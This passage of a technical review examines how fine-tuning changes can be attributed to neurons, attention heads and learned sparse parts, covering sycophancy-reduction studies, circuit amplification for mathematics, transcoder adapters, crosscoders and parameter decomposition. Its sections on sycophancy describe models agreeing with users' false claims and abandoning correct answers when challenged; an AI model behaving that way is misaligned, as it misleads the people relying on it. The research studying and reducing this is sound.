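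Restricting training protected other abilities. Qwen's average score on three general tests fell from 68.6 to 58.1 after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, but only to 67.3 when just the selected neurons were trained.

Wu and colleagues also report that ordinary full fine-tuning changed the weights of these neurons by only 2 to 13 per cent more than those of the other neurons, depending on the task. The selection therefore identifies neurons that are good to train, at least in these models, but gives little reason to attribute the effects of full fine-tuning to them.

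### Units chosen because they predict sycophancy

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used interpretability tools to choose which parts of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to train to make the models less sycophantic. They built a dataset of 20,000 prompts from public question collections, with matching sycophantic and honest answers from Google's Gemini. In one example, the sycophantic prompt includes the claim that an expert panel has linked the German Die Brücke artists to Impressionism. The sycophantic answer agrees with the claim, while the honest answer to a plain version of the question is Expressionism.

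The researchers fed about 1,200 of the examples through each model and through published sparse autoencoders for its MLP blocks. For every autoencoder feature, they recorded the average and the highest activity in the text. They then trained one linear probe on the features from several layers together, nine in the smaller model and eleven in the larger, to tell sycophantic from honest examples. The probe's weights w for each layer show which features it relies on. Multiplying them by the autoencoder's decoder turns them back into a direction in the model's own activations:

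d = W_dec w

Finally, they pooled the entries of d from all the chosen layers and kept the largest, stopping when these made up 20 per cent of the total absolute weight. This left 3.2 per cent of the units in the 2B model and 2.8 per cent in the 9B model.

The units that the paper calls neurons are probably coordinates of the residual stream. The vector d has the width of the MLP block's input, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, while each block has 9,216 neurons. For each selected index i, O'Brien and colleagues unfreeze column i of the gate and input matrices and row i of the output matrix. In PyTorch's layout, all the neurons in a layer read and write coordinate i of the residual stream through those weights. If the matrices were transposed, the indices would refer to neurons, but only to the first quarter of them, and entry i of d would have no particular connection to neuron i. In either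 case, the method trains a small and well-defined set of weights, but it doesn't isolate the "few bad neurons" in the paper's title.

The sycophantic and honest examples differ in their prompts as well as their answers, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the false claim in the prompt. The paper also reports conflicting accuracies. In one place, the autoencoder probe reaches 93 to 100 per cent and a probe on raw activations reaches 100 per cent. In another, they reach about 80 and 60 per cent respectively.

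### What the sycophancy training changed

For training, O'Brien and colleagues paired honest answers with sycophantic prompts and minimised

L = L_model + αD_KL + βH(p)

The first term is the usual loss on the answer. D_KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and H(p) is the entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out they are. Training used AdamW with weight decay and a gradient mask, so the unselected weights in the masked matrices may have shrunk slightly.

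O'Brien and colleagues compared the result with two existing methods. Synthetic data intervention fine-tunes the model on questions where the user's opinion is irrelevant to the right answer. Supervised Pinpoint Tuning selects attention heads by path patching, a form of activation patching, and trains only those heads. For this method they used 48 heads, which is 23 per cent of the heads in the 2B model and 7 per cent in the 9B model. They also repeated their own method with a probe on raw activations for comparison.

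Each cell below gives the score for the 2B model and then the 9B model. Lower is better, except in the row for neutral answers. The first four rows come from a test called Syco-Bench, and the last three show how often the model chose the answer that suited the user.

| Test | Untrained | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning | Raw-activation probe | Autoencoder probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the user's side | −0.28 / 1.21 | −1.82 / −0.89 | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.42 |
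| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 / 4.25 | −0.36 / 5.22 | 4.34 / 3.64 | 2.35 / 1.51 | 2.68 / 1.80 |
| Favouring the user's ideas | 0.53 / 0.98 | −0.74 / 0.99 | −0.04 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 |
| Accepting delusions | 2.90 / 3.00 | 3.52 / 3.55 | 2.50 / 2.30 | 3.35 / 2.20 | 3.30 / 3.43 |
| Open-ended, sycophantic | 37.0% / 33.3% | 48.1% / 40.7% | 37.0% / 33.3% | 44.4% / 29.6% | 37.0% / 44.4% |
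| Open-ended, neutral | 69.2% / 69.2% | 50.0% / 46.2% | 69.2% / 69.2% | 53.8% / 69.2% | 61.5% / 69.2% |
| NLP research questions (NLP) | 91.3% / 98.6% | 49.3% / 98.6% | 89.8% / 98.7% | 50.3% / 79.9% | 50.0% / 83.4% |
| Political questions (POLI) | 50.2% / 74.2% | 49.1% / 74.6% | 50.1% / 74.0% | 86.4% / 92.2% | 79.6% / 86.1% |
| Philosophy questions (PHIL) | 90.4% / 98.7% | 79.7% / 98.7% | 90.4% / 99.3% | 54.0% / 69.6% | 50.2% / 60.8% |

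The abstract wrongly claims that the method matches or exceeds the best existing results on POLI. Both models got worse on political questions. After training, the 2B model chose the user's side 79.6 per cent of the time, up from about half, and the 9B model did so 86.1 per cent of the time, up from 74.2. Of the nine measures, the autoencoder-based method improved three and worsened five in the 2B model, and improved five and worsened three in the 9B model. The open-ended test has only 53 questions, so small changes in its results mean little.

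The large improvements on NLP and PHIL are also hard to interpret. In the 2B model, both scores fell to almost exactly 50 per cent, which is about what a model would score on a balanced test with two answers if it either ignored the user's opinion or guessed. A test of general ability might have distinguished these explanations, but none was included.

The results also do not show that these units are a better place to intervene than attention heads. Pinpoint tuning hardly changed the multiple-choice scores, but it lowered all four Syco-Bench scores in the 9B model. The two methods also used different training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of which parts were trained.

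The comparison between the two probes is the most useful part of the study for attribution. O'Brien and colleagues report that the probes gave their largest weights to very different units, yet training either selection produced much the same pattern in both models: less mirroring, lower scores on NLP and PHIL, and higher scores on POLI. The autoencoder version did better on most measures in the 2B model, and the raw-activation version did better on most in the 9B model. The data, loss and layers, which were the same in both runs, probably explain the pattern better than the choice of units within those layers.

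### Whether sycophancy is in the MLP blocks or the heads

A probe and an intervention can point to different components. A probe may pick out activity the model never uses, or miss components that matter. For example, a neuron might have the same activity in every conversation and always push the model towards agreement. A probe can learn nothing from its constant activity, but turning the neuron down would make the model less sycophantic.

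Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found this kind of gap in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They studied one form of sycophancy, in which the model gives a correct answer, the user objects with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. In Gemma, probes detected it with 99.6 per cent accuracy from the residual stream and 97.3 per cent from MLP activations. Probes on single attention heads were accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers.

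The researchers then added each probe's direction to the activations it came from, with a negative sign to reduce sycophancy. The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering MLP activations | 43.9% | 44.4% |
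| Random direction in MLP activations | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Steering selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering along the MLP direction worked no better than steering along a random one, even though the MLP direction came from a very accurate probe. Steering more MLP layers at once gave worse results. In Llama, steering four of them reduced the accuracy of the model's first answers, given before the user objected, from 51.8 to 41.5 per cent. Steering the heads clearly worked, especially in Llama, though Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, which may have favoured this method.

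The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection, while those with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. This suggests that the first group may carry the objection forward to the tokens where the model writes its new answer.

This need not conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, because the two groups studied different behaviours in different models. To switch its answer after an objection, a model must move information between turns, and it does this through attention. Agreeing with a false claim in a single prompt may depend more on how the model processes the claim after reading it.

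Both could be right even for the same behaviour. A frozen head might carry the objection to the final token, and a later MLP block might turn it into a change of answer. Steering the head would then reduce sycophancy, and so would training the MLP block to stop responding to the objection. The failure of MLP steering doesn't rule this out, because new weights can change how the block responds to a particular signal and a fixed vector can't.

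One could test this by training MLP weights in Llama-3.2-3B on conversations with objections, then measuring the outputs of Genadi and colleagues' heads. If the model switched less often but the heads still carried the same information, the new weights would be acting after those heads. The steering results are currently better evidence than the training results about which components the untrained model uses. The training results show only that changes elsewhere can also affect some forms of sycophancy.

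### Finding the word where a solution goes wrong

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, apply selective training to mathematics, choosing the components by intervention. Because a solution has hundreds of tokens, they first look for the token where it goes wrong. They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from 100 templates by varying the details. For each problem they collected one correct and one incorrect solution, one generated by always taking the most likely token and the other by sampling.

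Treating the first token that differs as the error is simple, but it can pick out a difference that doesn't matter. In one pair about a school year with 67 pupils, the solutions first differ in whether a comma or a full stop follows "girls", and the model can still get the right answer after either.

The better method, which Prakash and colleagues call branching, feeds the model longer and longer pieces of the incorrect solution. After each added token, the model finishes the problem by always choosing its most likely next token. The pivotal token is the one that changes the final answer from correct to incorrect. In the school example, adding "no" after "6 girls were absent, but" leads the model to a wrong answer, whereas the correct solution continues with "the". Each training example consists of the text before the pivotal token, the desired token and the undesired token. If the model's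 most likely solution is incorrect, the same procedure finds the token that changes the final answer from incorrect to correct.

### Doubling components to choose them

The next step trains a mask with one value mᵢ for each MLP neuron and for each head's query, key and value matrices. The mask changes a component's output hᵢ as follows:

hᵢ → mᵢ · 2hᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)hᵢ = (1 + mᵢ)hᵢ

At m = 0 the output stays the same, and at m = 1 it doubles. With all weights frozen, training minimises

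−(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λΣmᵢ

The penalty keeps most mask values at zero. The remaining components are those that, when doubled, help the model choose the right word at the decisive point, so the selection is based on a causal effect.

Doubling a neuron or a value matrix strengthens its contribution, while doubling a query makes the head's attention more selective. If two tokens have match scores of 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets 73 per cent of the head's attention. Doubling the query makes the scores 2 and 0, which raises that share to 88 per cent.

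Finally, Prakash and colleagues remove the mask and train the weights of the selected components for 50 steps, again to raise the desired token's logit above that of the undesired one. They keep whichever version does best on separate validation problems. They also trained every component on the same examples without a mask, and trained LoRA on ordinary solutions. These are the accuracies on new problems with the branching method:

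| Model | Share of components selected | Base model | Selected components | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

The largest gain from training only selected components was 11.4 points, in Gemma-2-2B. The paper reports that this changed "as little as" 1.59 per cent of components, but that was the largest share changed in any of the four models.

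The updated models improved on new problems, but the gains may not extend much further. The new problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the models may partly have learned what to do at particular points in familiar stories. On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models gained at most 0.8 points.

### How small the selection really is

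The selections are larger than the percentages suggest, because the percentages count each neuron and each query matrix as one component. In Gemma-2-2B, a neuron has 6,912 weights and one head's query matrix has about 590,000. On average, the mask selected 180 of the model's 208 query matrices, 75 of its 104 key matrices, 61 of its 104 value matrices and 3,969 neurons, which together contain roughly 8 per cent of the model's weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the selected 0.17 per cent of components includes about half of the query matrices and contains nearly 7 per cent of the weights. The update is still restricted, but a selection that includes most of the attention heads is not very localized.

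The selection wasn't very stable either. In Gemma-2-9B, the number of selected neurons was 649 with a standard deviation of 449, while accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Quite different masks therefore seem to have led to similar accuracy, as one would expect when several components can perform the same function.

Selecting components made no clear difference to accuracy. Averaged over the four models, training only the selected components gained 7.2 points, and training everything gained 7.5. Finding the right token mattered much more. When the token was chosen by the simpler method of taking the first difference, training the selected components gained only 3.2 points on average.

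Prakash and colleagues argue that sparse updates also protect the model's other abilities. With the branching method, scores on four general tests changed by −0.6 to +2.0 points, whether they trained only the selected components or all of them. The mask did help with the simpler method. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 0.4 with it. Restricting training may therefore protect other abilities when the training examples are poor, but it added little when they were good.

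These experiments show that doubling the selected components helps the base model at the decisive words, and that training only those components produces most or all of the gain from training everything. One could test whether unrestricted training relies on the same components by taking the model in which every component was trained and restoring the base weights outside the selected set. If accuracy stayed high, the unrestricted model's gain would also come from changes to the selected components.

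## Describing a fine-tuning change with sparse, interpretable parts

Layers, heads and neurons are convenient units for attribution because the model already has them, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Two recent methods learn more interpretable units from data. One describes the change in an already fine-tuned model's MLP blocks as sparse features. The other splits the base model's weights into small parts, then fine-tunes only the strength of a few of them.

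### Transcoder adapters

A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP block. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the block's output from the block's input. Researchers usually train transcoders to imitate the whole block, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained them to imitate only the change that fine-tuning made to it. For an input x, the transcoder adapter in one layer computes

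a(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of W_enc determines what one feature responds to, and the matching column of W_dec determines what the feature writes.

The adapter runs beside the base model's frozen MLP block in what Hu and colleagues call the replacement model. If ĥ is this model's residual stream, layer ℓ computes

ĥ′ = ĥ_(ℓ−1) + Attn_tuned(ĥ_(ℓ−1))

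ĥ_ℓ = ĥ′ + MLP_base(ĥ′) + T(ĥ′)

All attention blocks come from the tuned model. If T equalled MLP_tuned − MLP_base on every input, the replacement model would behave exactly like the tuned model.

Training changes only the adapters and minimises five terms. In the table, y is the tuned model's output probabilities, h is its residual stream, and ŷ is the replacement model's output. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

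| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Output | KL(y, ŷ) | Different predictions |
| Residual stream | Σ_ℓ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖² | Different activations after each layer |
| Bridge to the tuned model | Σ_ℓ KL(y, tuned layers after ℓ applied to ĥ_ℓ) | Activations that the tuned model's later layers cannot use |
| Bridge from the tuned model | Σ_ℓ KL(y, replacement layers after ℓ applied to h_ℓ) | Later adapters that fail on the tuned model's own activations |
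| Sparsity | Σ_ℓ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖aᵢ | Active features, weighted by the length of the vector wᵢ they write |

The bridging terms matter for attribution because they help place features in the right layer. Suppose the adapter in layer 10 misses part of the change and the adapter in layer 15 makes up for it. The final output is then correct, but the features are in the wrong layer. The tuned model's own layer 15 would not make this correction, so the first bridging term penalises the error. Hu and colleagues checked the result by putting adapter layers into the tuned model one at a time and in groups. The predictions always differed less than when adapters replaced every layer, which suggests that each adapter approximates its own layer.

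Transcoder adapters are sparse only in that few of their features are active at a time, and they are not parameter-efficient. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and 8,192 features per layer, the adapters have about 1.6 billion parameters, more than a fifth of the model's own count.

### How closely the adapters match the tuned model

Hu and colleagues studied two pairs of models. The smaller pair was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. The larger pair was Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The adapters for both pairs were trained on 50,000 reasoning transcripts written by QwQ-32B.

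Two comparisons put the results in context. The hybrid model has the tuned model's attention blocks and the base model's MLP blocks, with no adapters, so it shows how much of the change comes from outside the MLP blocks. The other comparison starts from the hybrid and fine-tunes its MLP blocks directly to imitate the tuned model, using the same kind of transcripts. It shows roughly how well any change to the MLP blocks could do with this data. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from that of the tuned 7B model:

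| Model | Disagreement with the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid model | 28.5% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| Adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned MLP blocks | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapters close 75 per cent of the gap between the hybrid and the fine-tuned MLP blocks, and the densest close 97 per cent. Transcoders that imitate whole MLP blocks typically need 20 to 200 active features per token, presumably per layer. The change from fine-tuning is therefore much easier to describe than the block itself.

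The adapters also reproduced most of the reasoning behaviour. On three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond's science questions, the hybrid model averaged 29.4 per cent accuracy with answers of about 1,200 tokens. Adapters with 1.4 active features per token raised accuracy to 55.2 per cent and answer length to 7,200 tokens. The adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy for the larger pair, but fell short of the tuned model for the smaller pair. The fine-tuned MLP blocks fell short by about as much, so the difference in training data probably explains most of the smaller pair's gap.

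However, the replacement model was less stable than the original. Hu and colleagues cut off answers that became repetitive, which happened in 0.2 per cent of answers from the tuned model, 8.3 per cent from the model with the 1.4-feature adapters and 31.6 per cent from the hybrid. The hybrid's poor results may therefore come partly from combining attention and MLP blocks that were never trained together. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the hybrid's accuracy, and retraining its normalisation parameters had little effect.

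Interpretability was tested by having a language model describe each feature from up to ten passages that activated it most strongly, then use the description to pick out, from ten texts, the five that activated the feature. Accuracy was 82 to 84 per cent for the smaller pair's features and 80 per cent for ordinary MLP neurons. When the five texts were a random sample of those that activated the feature, accuracy fell to between 69 and 73 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The descriptions thus fit a feature's strongest activations better than its typical ones.

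### What kinds of features the adapters learned

Hu and colleagues had a language model sort the features for the 7B pair into classes. About 48 per cent were general language features, which respond to things like punctuation and common words. Another 37 per cent concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9 per cent seemed specific to reasoning models, such as features that made the word "Wait" more likely or responded when the model revisited an assumption.

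The researchers measured each class's effect in three ways. They removed it while the model read fixed transcripts and recorded the change in predictions. They removed it from the full adapter and generated new answers. Finally, they added it to the hybrid model, together with a small set of "template" features that respond only to formatting tokens in the prompt and that the model needs to write coherently. Accuracy and length are averages over the four tests:

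| Class | Number of features | Change in predictions (KL) | Accuracy and length when added | Accuracy and length when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | 0.053 | +3.1 points, +2,729 tokens | −2.9 points, −4,422 tokens |
| Domain-specific | 64,500 | 0.025 | +1.3 points, +283 tokens | −1.7 points, −1,186 tokens |
| General language | 84,700 | 0.054 | +2.0 points, +898 tokens | −2.7 points, −2,240 tokens |

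Removing reasoning features mostly affected words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", while removing domain features affected numbers and symbols. The reasoning features had the largest effect on accuracy as well as length, although there were far fewer of them. The classes differ by less than two points in accuracy, which could be chance. Reasoning features add about 890 tokens per point of accuracy, and domain features about 210. Hu and colleagues' conclusion that features unrelated to reasoning disproportionately affect accuracy rather than length is therefore true only of the ratio between the two.

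Perhaps most surprisingly, the 811 template features alone raise the hybrid's accuracy from 29.4 to 46.5 per cent, two-thirds of the full adapter's gain, while its answers remain short. Some of the formatting tokens come before the question, so what the features add at those tokens is the same for every question, as with a steering vector. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from putting the model into a state in which the tuned attention and base MLP blocks work together, with little change to how it solves problems.

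A feature shows that the MLP's output changed on certain inputs, but not that fine-tuning created a new representation. Suppose a base MLP block adds 2d to the stream whenever it reads computer code, and the tuned block adds 3d. The difference is d on every piece of code, so the adapter learns a "code" feature, even though the base model already recognised code and wrote in that direction. Hu and colleagues make the same point about outputs that fine-tuning has slightly rotated or rescaled. Such small adjustments could account for many of the general language features, so the 48 per cent doesn't mean that half of what the model learned was general language.

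### Tracing the word "Wait"

In one example, the 7B reasoning model reaches the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, but its most likely next word is "Wait". Hu and colleagues estimated how much each feature and each earlier token contributed to this prediction.

The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features depended on template features and on information from earlier tokens, but hardly on any other adapter features. The answer "70" made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt about it. The researchers infer that the changed MLP computation triggers hesitation automatically, although the base model's MLP blocks might still do some checking.

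To test this, they selected every feature that had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens it promoted most, which gave 4,812 features. Together with the 811 template features, these make up 2.5 per cent of the adapter's 229,000 features. The results for the frequency of "wait" were clear:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without both groups | 0.5 |
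| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 5.5 |

Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably makes the word rarer. But adding both groups to the hybrid also restored about three-quarters of the full adapter's answer length, and neither group by itself had much effect on hesitation. Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

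Removing both groups from the full adapter cut answer length by more than half, from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on one mathematics test. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four tests and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the hardest, AIME 2025. Much of the hesitation therefore contributes little to accuracy on these problems. Adding the template features to the hybrid is enough to raise accuracy substantially, but these results show that they are largely unnecessary in the full adapter, presumably because other features can have the same effect.

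Hu and colleagues then subtracted these features' outputs, at half strength, from the original reasoning model. Its answers also became shorter, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. This shows that the features describe something in the tuned model itself, not only in the replacement built to imitate it.

### What the adapters leave out

The adapters describe only changes to MLP blocks. The replacement model already includes any changes to attention, embeddings and normalisation, so no feature represents them. The features also don't represent mediation by unchanged MLP blocks, even when it has a large effect on behaviour.

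This weakens Hu and colleagues' conclusion that hesitation depends largely on the base model's computation, because the attention blocks in their analysis came from the reasoning model. Fine-tuning could have trained those blocks to carry signals about doubt or about finished answers. The hybrid's low scores show that the attention changes are not sufficient for reasoning, but they could still be necessary. Combining the base model's attention with the tuned MLP blocks would help test whether they are.

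A LoRA adapter trained only on MLP matrices would suit this method particularly well because attention would be identical in both models. The hybrid would then be the base model, and the features could in principle account for the whole update.

### Comparison with crosscoders

A crosscoder is a more general tool for comparing two models. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with one shared list of feature strengths fⱼ(x). Each feature has a separate vector for each model:

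h_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d_(base,j)

h_tuned ≈ b_tuned + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d_(tuned,j)

A feature seems to be specific to the tuned model if its vector is long in that model and close to zero in the base model. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training penalty can produce this pattern even for features that aren't specific to the tuned model.

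The penalty is proportional to the length of both vectors. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the base model. With fⱼ fixed at 1 and a penalty weight of 0.4, the trained base length b is the value that minimises (0.2 − b)² + 0.4b, which is zero. The same calculation for the tuned model gives a length of 0.8. The concept therefore looks exclusive to the tuned model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one feature for the tuned model and different features for the base model.

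To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues rescale the tuned model's vector to fit each model's activations as closely as possible. In the example, the best scales are 0.25 for the base model and 1.25 for the tuned model, which gives the correct ratio of 0.2. They tested crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Under the usual length penalty, 3,176 features looked specific to the chat model, but most were not. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text largely solved the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports that, in a simulation with known factors, an apparent difference between shared and exclusive features disappeared when the dictionary was much larger than the number of factors.

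Even the better crosscoder missed much of the change. The researchers added the chat model's features to the base model's activations at layer 13 and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This reduced the difference in predictions by 78 per cent near the start of a response, but by only 59 per cent over whole responses. Over whole responses, adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the difference slightly more than adding the features did.

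The results from this crosscoder, like those from the transcoder adapters, suggest that formatting tokens are important. About 40 per cent of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on these tokens. Copying the chat model's activations at only these tokens reduced the difference in predictions at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

Unlike transcoder adapters, crosscoders can compare models of different sizes or designs. Transcoder adapters are clearly better, though, for attributing a fine-tuning update to components. A crosscoder feature at layer 13 shows that the residual stream differs there, but the difference may have started in any earlier layer. A transcoder adapter assigns each change to one MLP block. Crosscoders may also be a poor fit for small fine-tuning adapters, since *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing versions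 miss the subtle changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues raise the concern, which applies to all these methods, that the sparse description may not be faithful to what the model computes. Neither crosscoders nor transcoder adapters can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses differently.

### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights of a single model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

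W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part reads along v_c and writes along u_c, like a rank-one adapter, but it describes weights the model already has. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Unlike singular value decomposition, the method allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions need not be perpendicular. An earlier version used a full-sized matrix for each part, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these with rank-one matrices to save computation.

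A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, so the method searches for one in which few parts matter on any given token. A second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part at each token. Training multiplies each part by a number between g and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. A part with g = 1 stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled to anywhere between zero and full strength. Some of these multipliers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage parts that matter on many different tokens.

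The damaging combinations guard against redundancy and cancellation, which make ordinary ablations misleading. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant parts together could miss them. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so this method must count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were used. On average, 205 parts mattered for each token. Many parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of "to be". Parts in attention matrices usually spanned several heads. But the description is incomplete. With only the important parts switched on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original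 model had reached that level after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations of parts also found some that still broke the model's predictions.

The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows that a few parts can be sufficient for a prediction without fully explaining it. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six parts are enough to raise this to 0.895, but when an optimiser chose the strengths of the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such combinations kept 150 parts, including some that presumably suppress competing predictions.

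Researchers can also use the parts to edit the model. A team at Goodfire, the company that developed the method, found a part that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":(". They rewrote its output direction by hand to promote "o", which made the model predict shocked faces such as ":o". The edit had about as few side effects as ordinary fine-tuning but performed less well.

### Fine-tuning one number

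A 2026 case study on the same model used these parts to restrict fine-tuning. It gave each selected part a trainable strength m_c, starting at 1, and left its directions fixed:

W(m) = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

This is similar to training one scale per attention head, except that each scale applies to a learned part instead of a head. The aim was to make the model unable to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English. Training raised the loss on German text up to 10.83, which is the loss when all 50,277 tokens are given equal probability, and penalised changes to predictions on English text.

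The researcher first trained the strengths of 16 parts that seemed related to German. With little German text, this did less damage to English than a rank-one LoRA adapter on every matrix, but LoRA did better with more text. Both methods usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian, because the training objective protected only English.

The parts' labels suggested why, since most described foreign languages in general and only one, in the value matrix of layer 3, mentioned German alone. Training only that part's strength worked better. The best solution made the strength negative, which reversed what the part wrote. This method needed only 4 German tokens to reduce the model's predictions of German to the level of guessing while raising the English loss by less than 0.1, whereas rank-one and rank-four LoRA needed 32. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but Italian got worse. The texts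 that activated the part showed that it also responded to Italian, so its label was incomplete.

The comparison with LoRA overstates how much less data the method needs, because the decomposition and the labels had already used much more German text. A more informative control trained a rank-one LoRA adapter only on the value matrix that contains the German part. This took fewer German tokens than LoRA on every matrix but more than training the single strength, and it badly damaged the other languages. The direction within the matrix therefore seems to matter, since the choice of matrix does not explain the result. However, the study did not compare the part with German directions found in other ways, such as by subtracting average activations on English text from those on German text.

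The result also doesn't show that the model's knowledge of German is in this part. The part's strength fell below zero before the model's loss on German reached the level of guessing, so removing the part presumably leaves some ability to predict German. A reversed part can push the model towards wrong words, and a model that is confidently wrong can have the same loss as one that guesses. Removing an ability is also the task best suited to rescaling, which cannot add new directions.

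### Explaining an update or constraining one

Transcoder adapters can be fitted to a model that someone else has tuned, which an auditor would need to do, and they have worked on models with 32 billion parameters. Rescaling weight parts covers attention as well as MLP blocks, but like other restricted updates, it reveals little about what unrestricted fine-tuning would have done.

Parameter decomposition is also unproven on large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the Goodfire method on a single matrix from Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Their own method, which ties each part to a sparse feature of the residual stream, scored 62 per cent. They ran both methods themselves,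 so the comparison may be biased against Goodfire's, but it is the best available evidence on larger models.

They also suggest combining the two approaches by decomposing the difference between a base and a tuned model. A simple version would express a finished update ΔW as changes in the strengths of the base model's parts, plus a remainder. A small remainder would mean that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened or weakened existing computation, while a large one would suggest that it had introduced new directions. Neither transcoder adapters nor crosscoders can make this distinction.

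## Whether the choice of units matters

Many studies of selective training attribute a behaviour to a set of units because training only those units produced it. This inference needs a control, because training different units might have produced the behaviour too.

Suppose a model has 100 components, and training any one of 20 of them is enough to produce a certain behaviour. A random set of ten components includes at least one of the 20 about 90 per cent of the time. If an interpretability method selects ten components and training them works, that is weak evidence for the method, since a random set would probably have worked too. If the behaviour could be produced only by training one particular component, a random set of ten would work 10 per cent of the time, and success would be much stronger evidence. Researchers have to train random sets to find out which case applies.

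The results in earlier sections are mixed. In the sycophancy study, two probes that favoured very different units led to similar changes in behaviour, and in the mathematics study, training only the selected components worked about as well as training everything. But the layers that Adaptive-LoRA selected gave clearly lower perplexity than random layers.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on model editing, which changes single facts stored in a model, ran into this problem early. Researchers often chose where to edit by causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carry information about the answer. On average, restoring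 activations had the largest effect in early to middle MLP layers, so the editing method ROME rewrites facts there.

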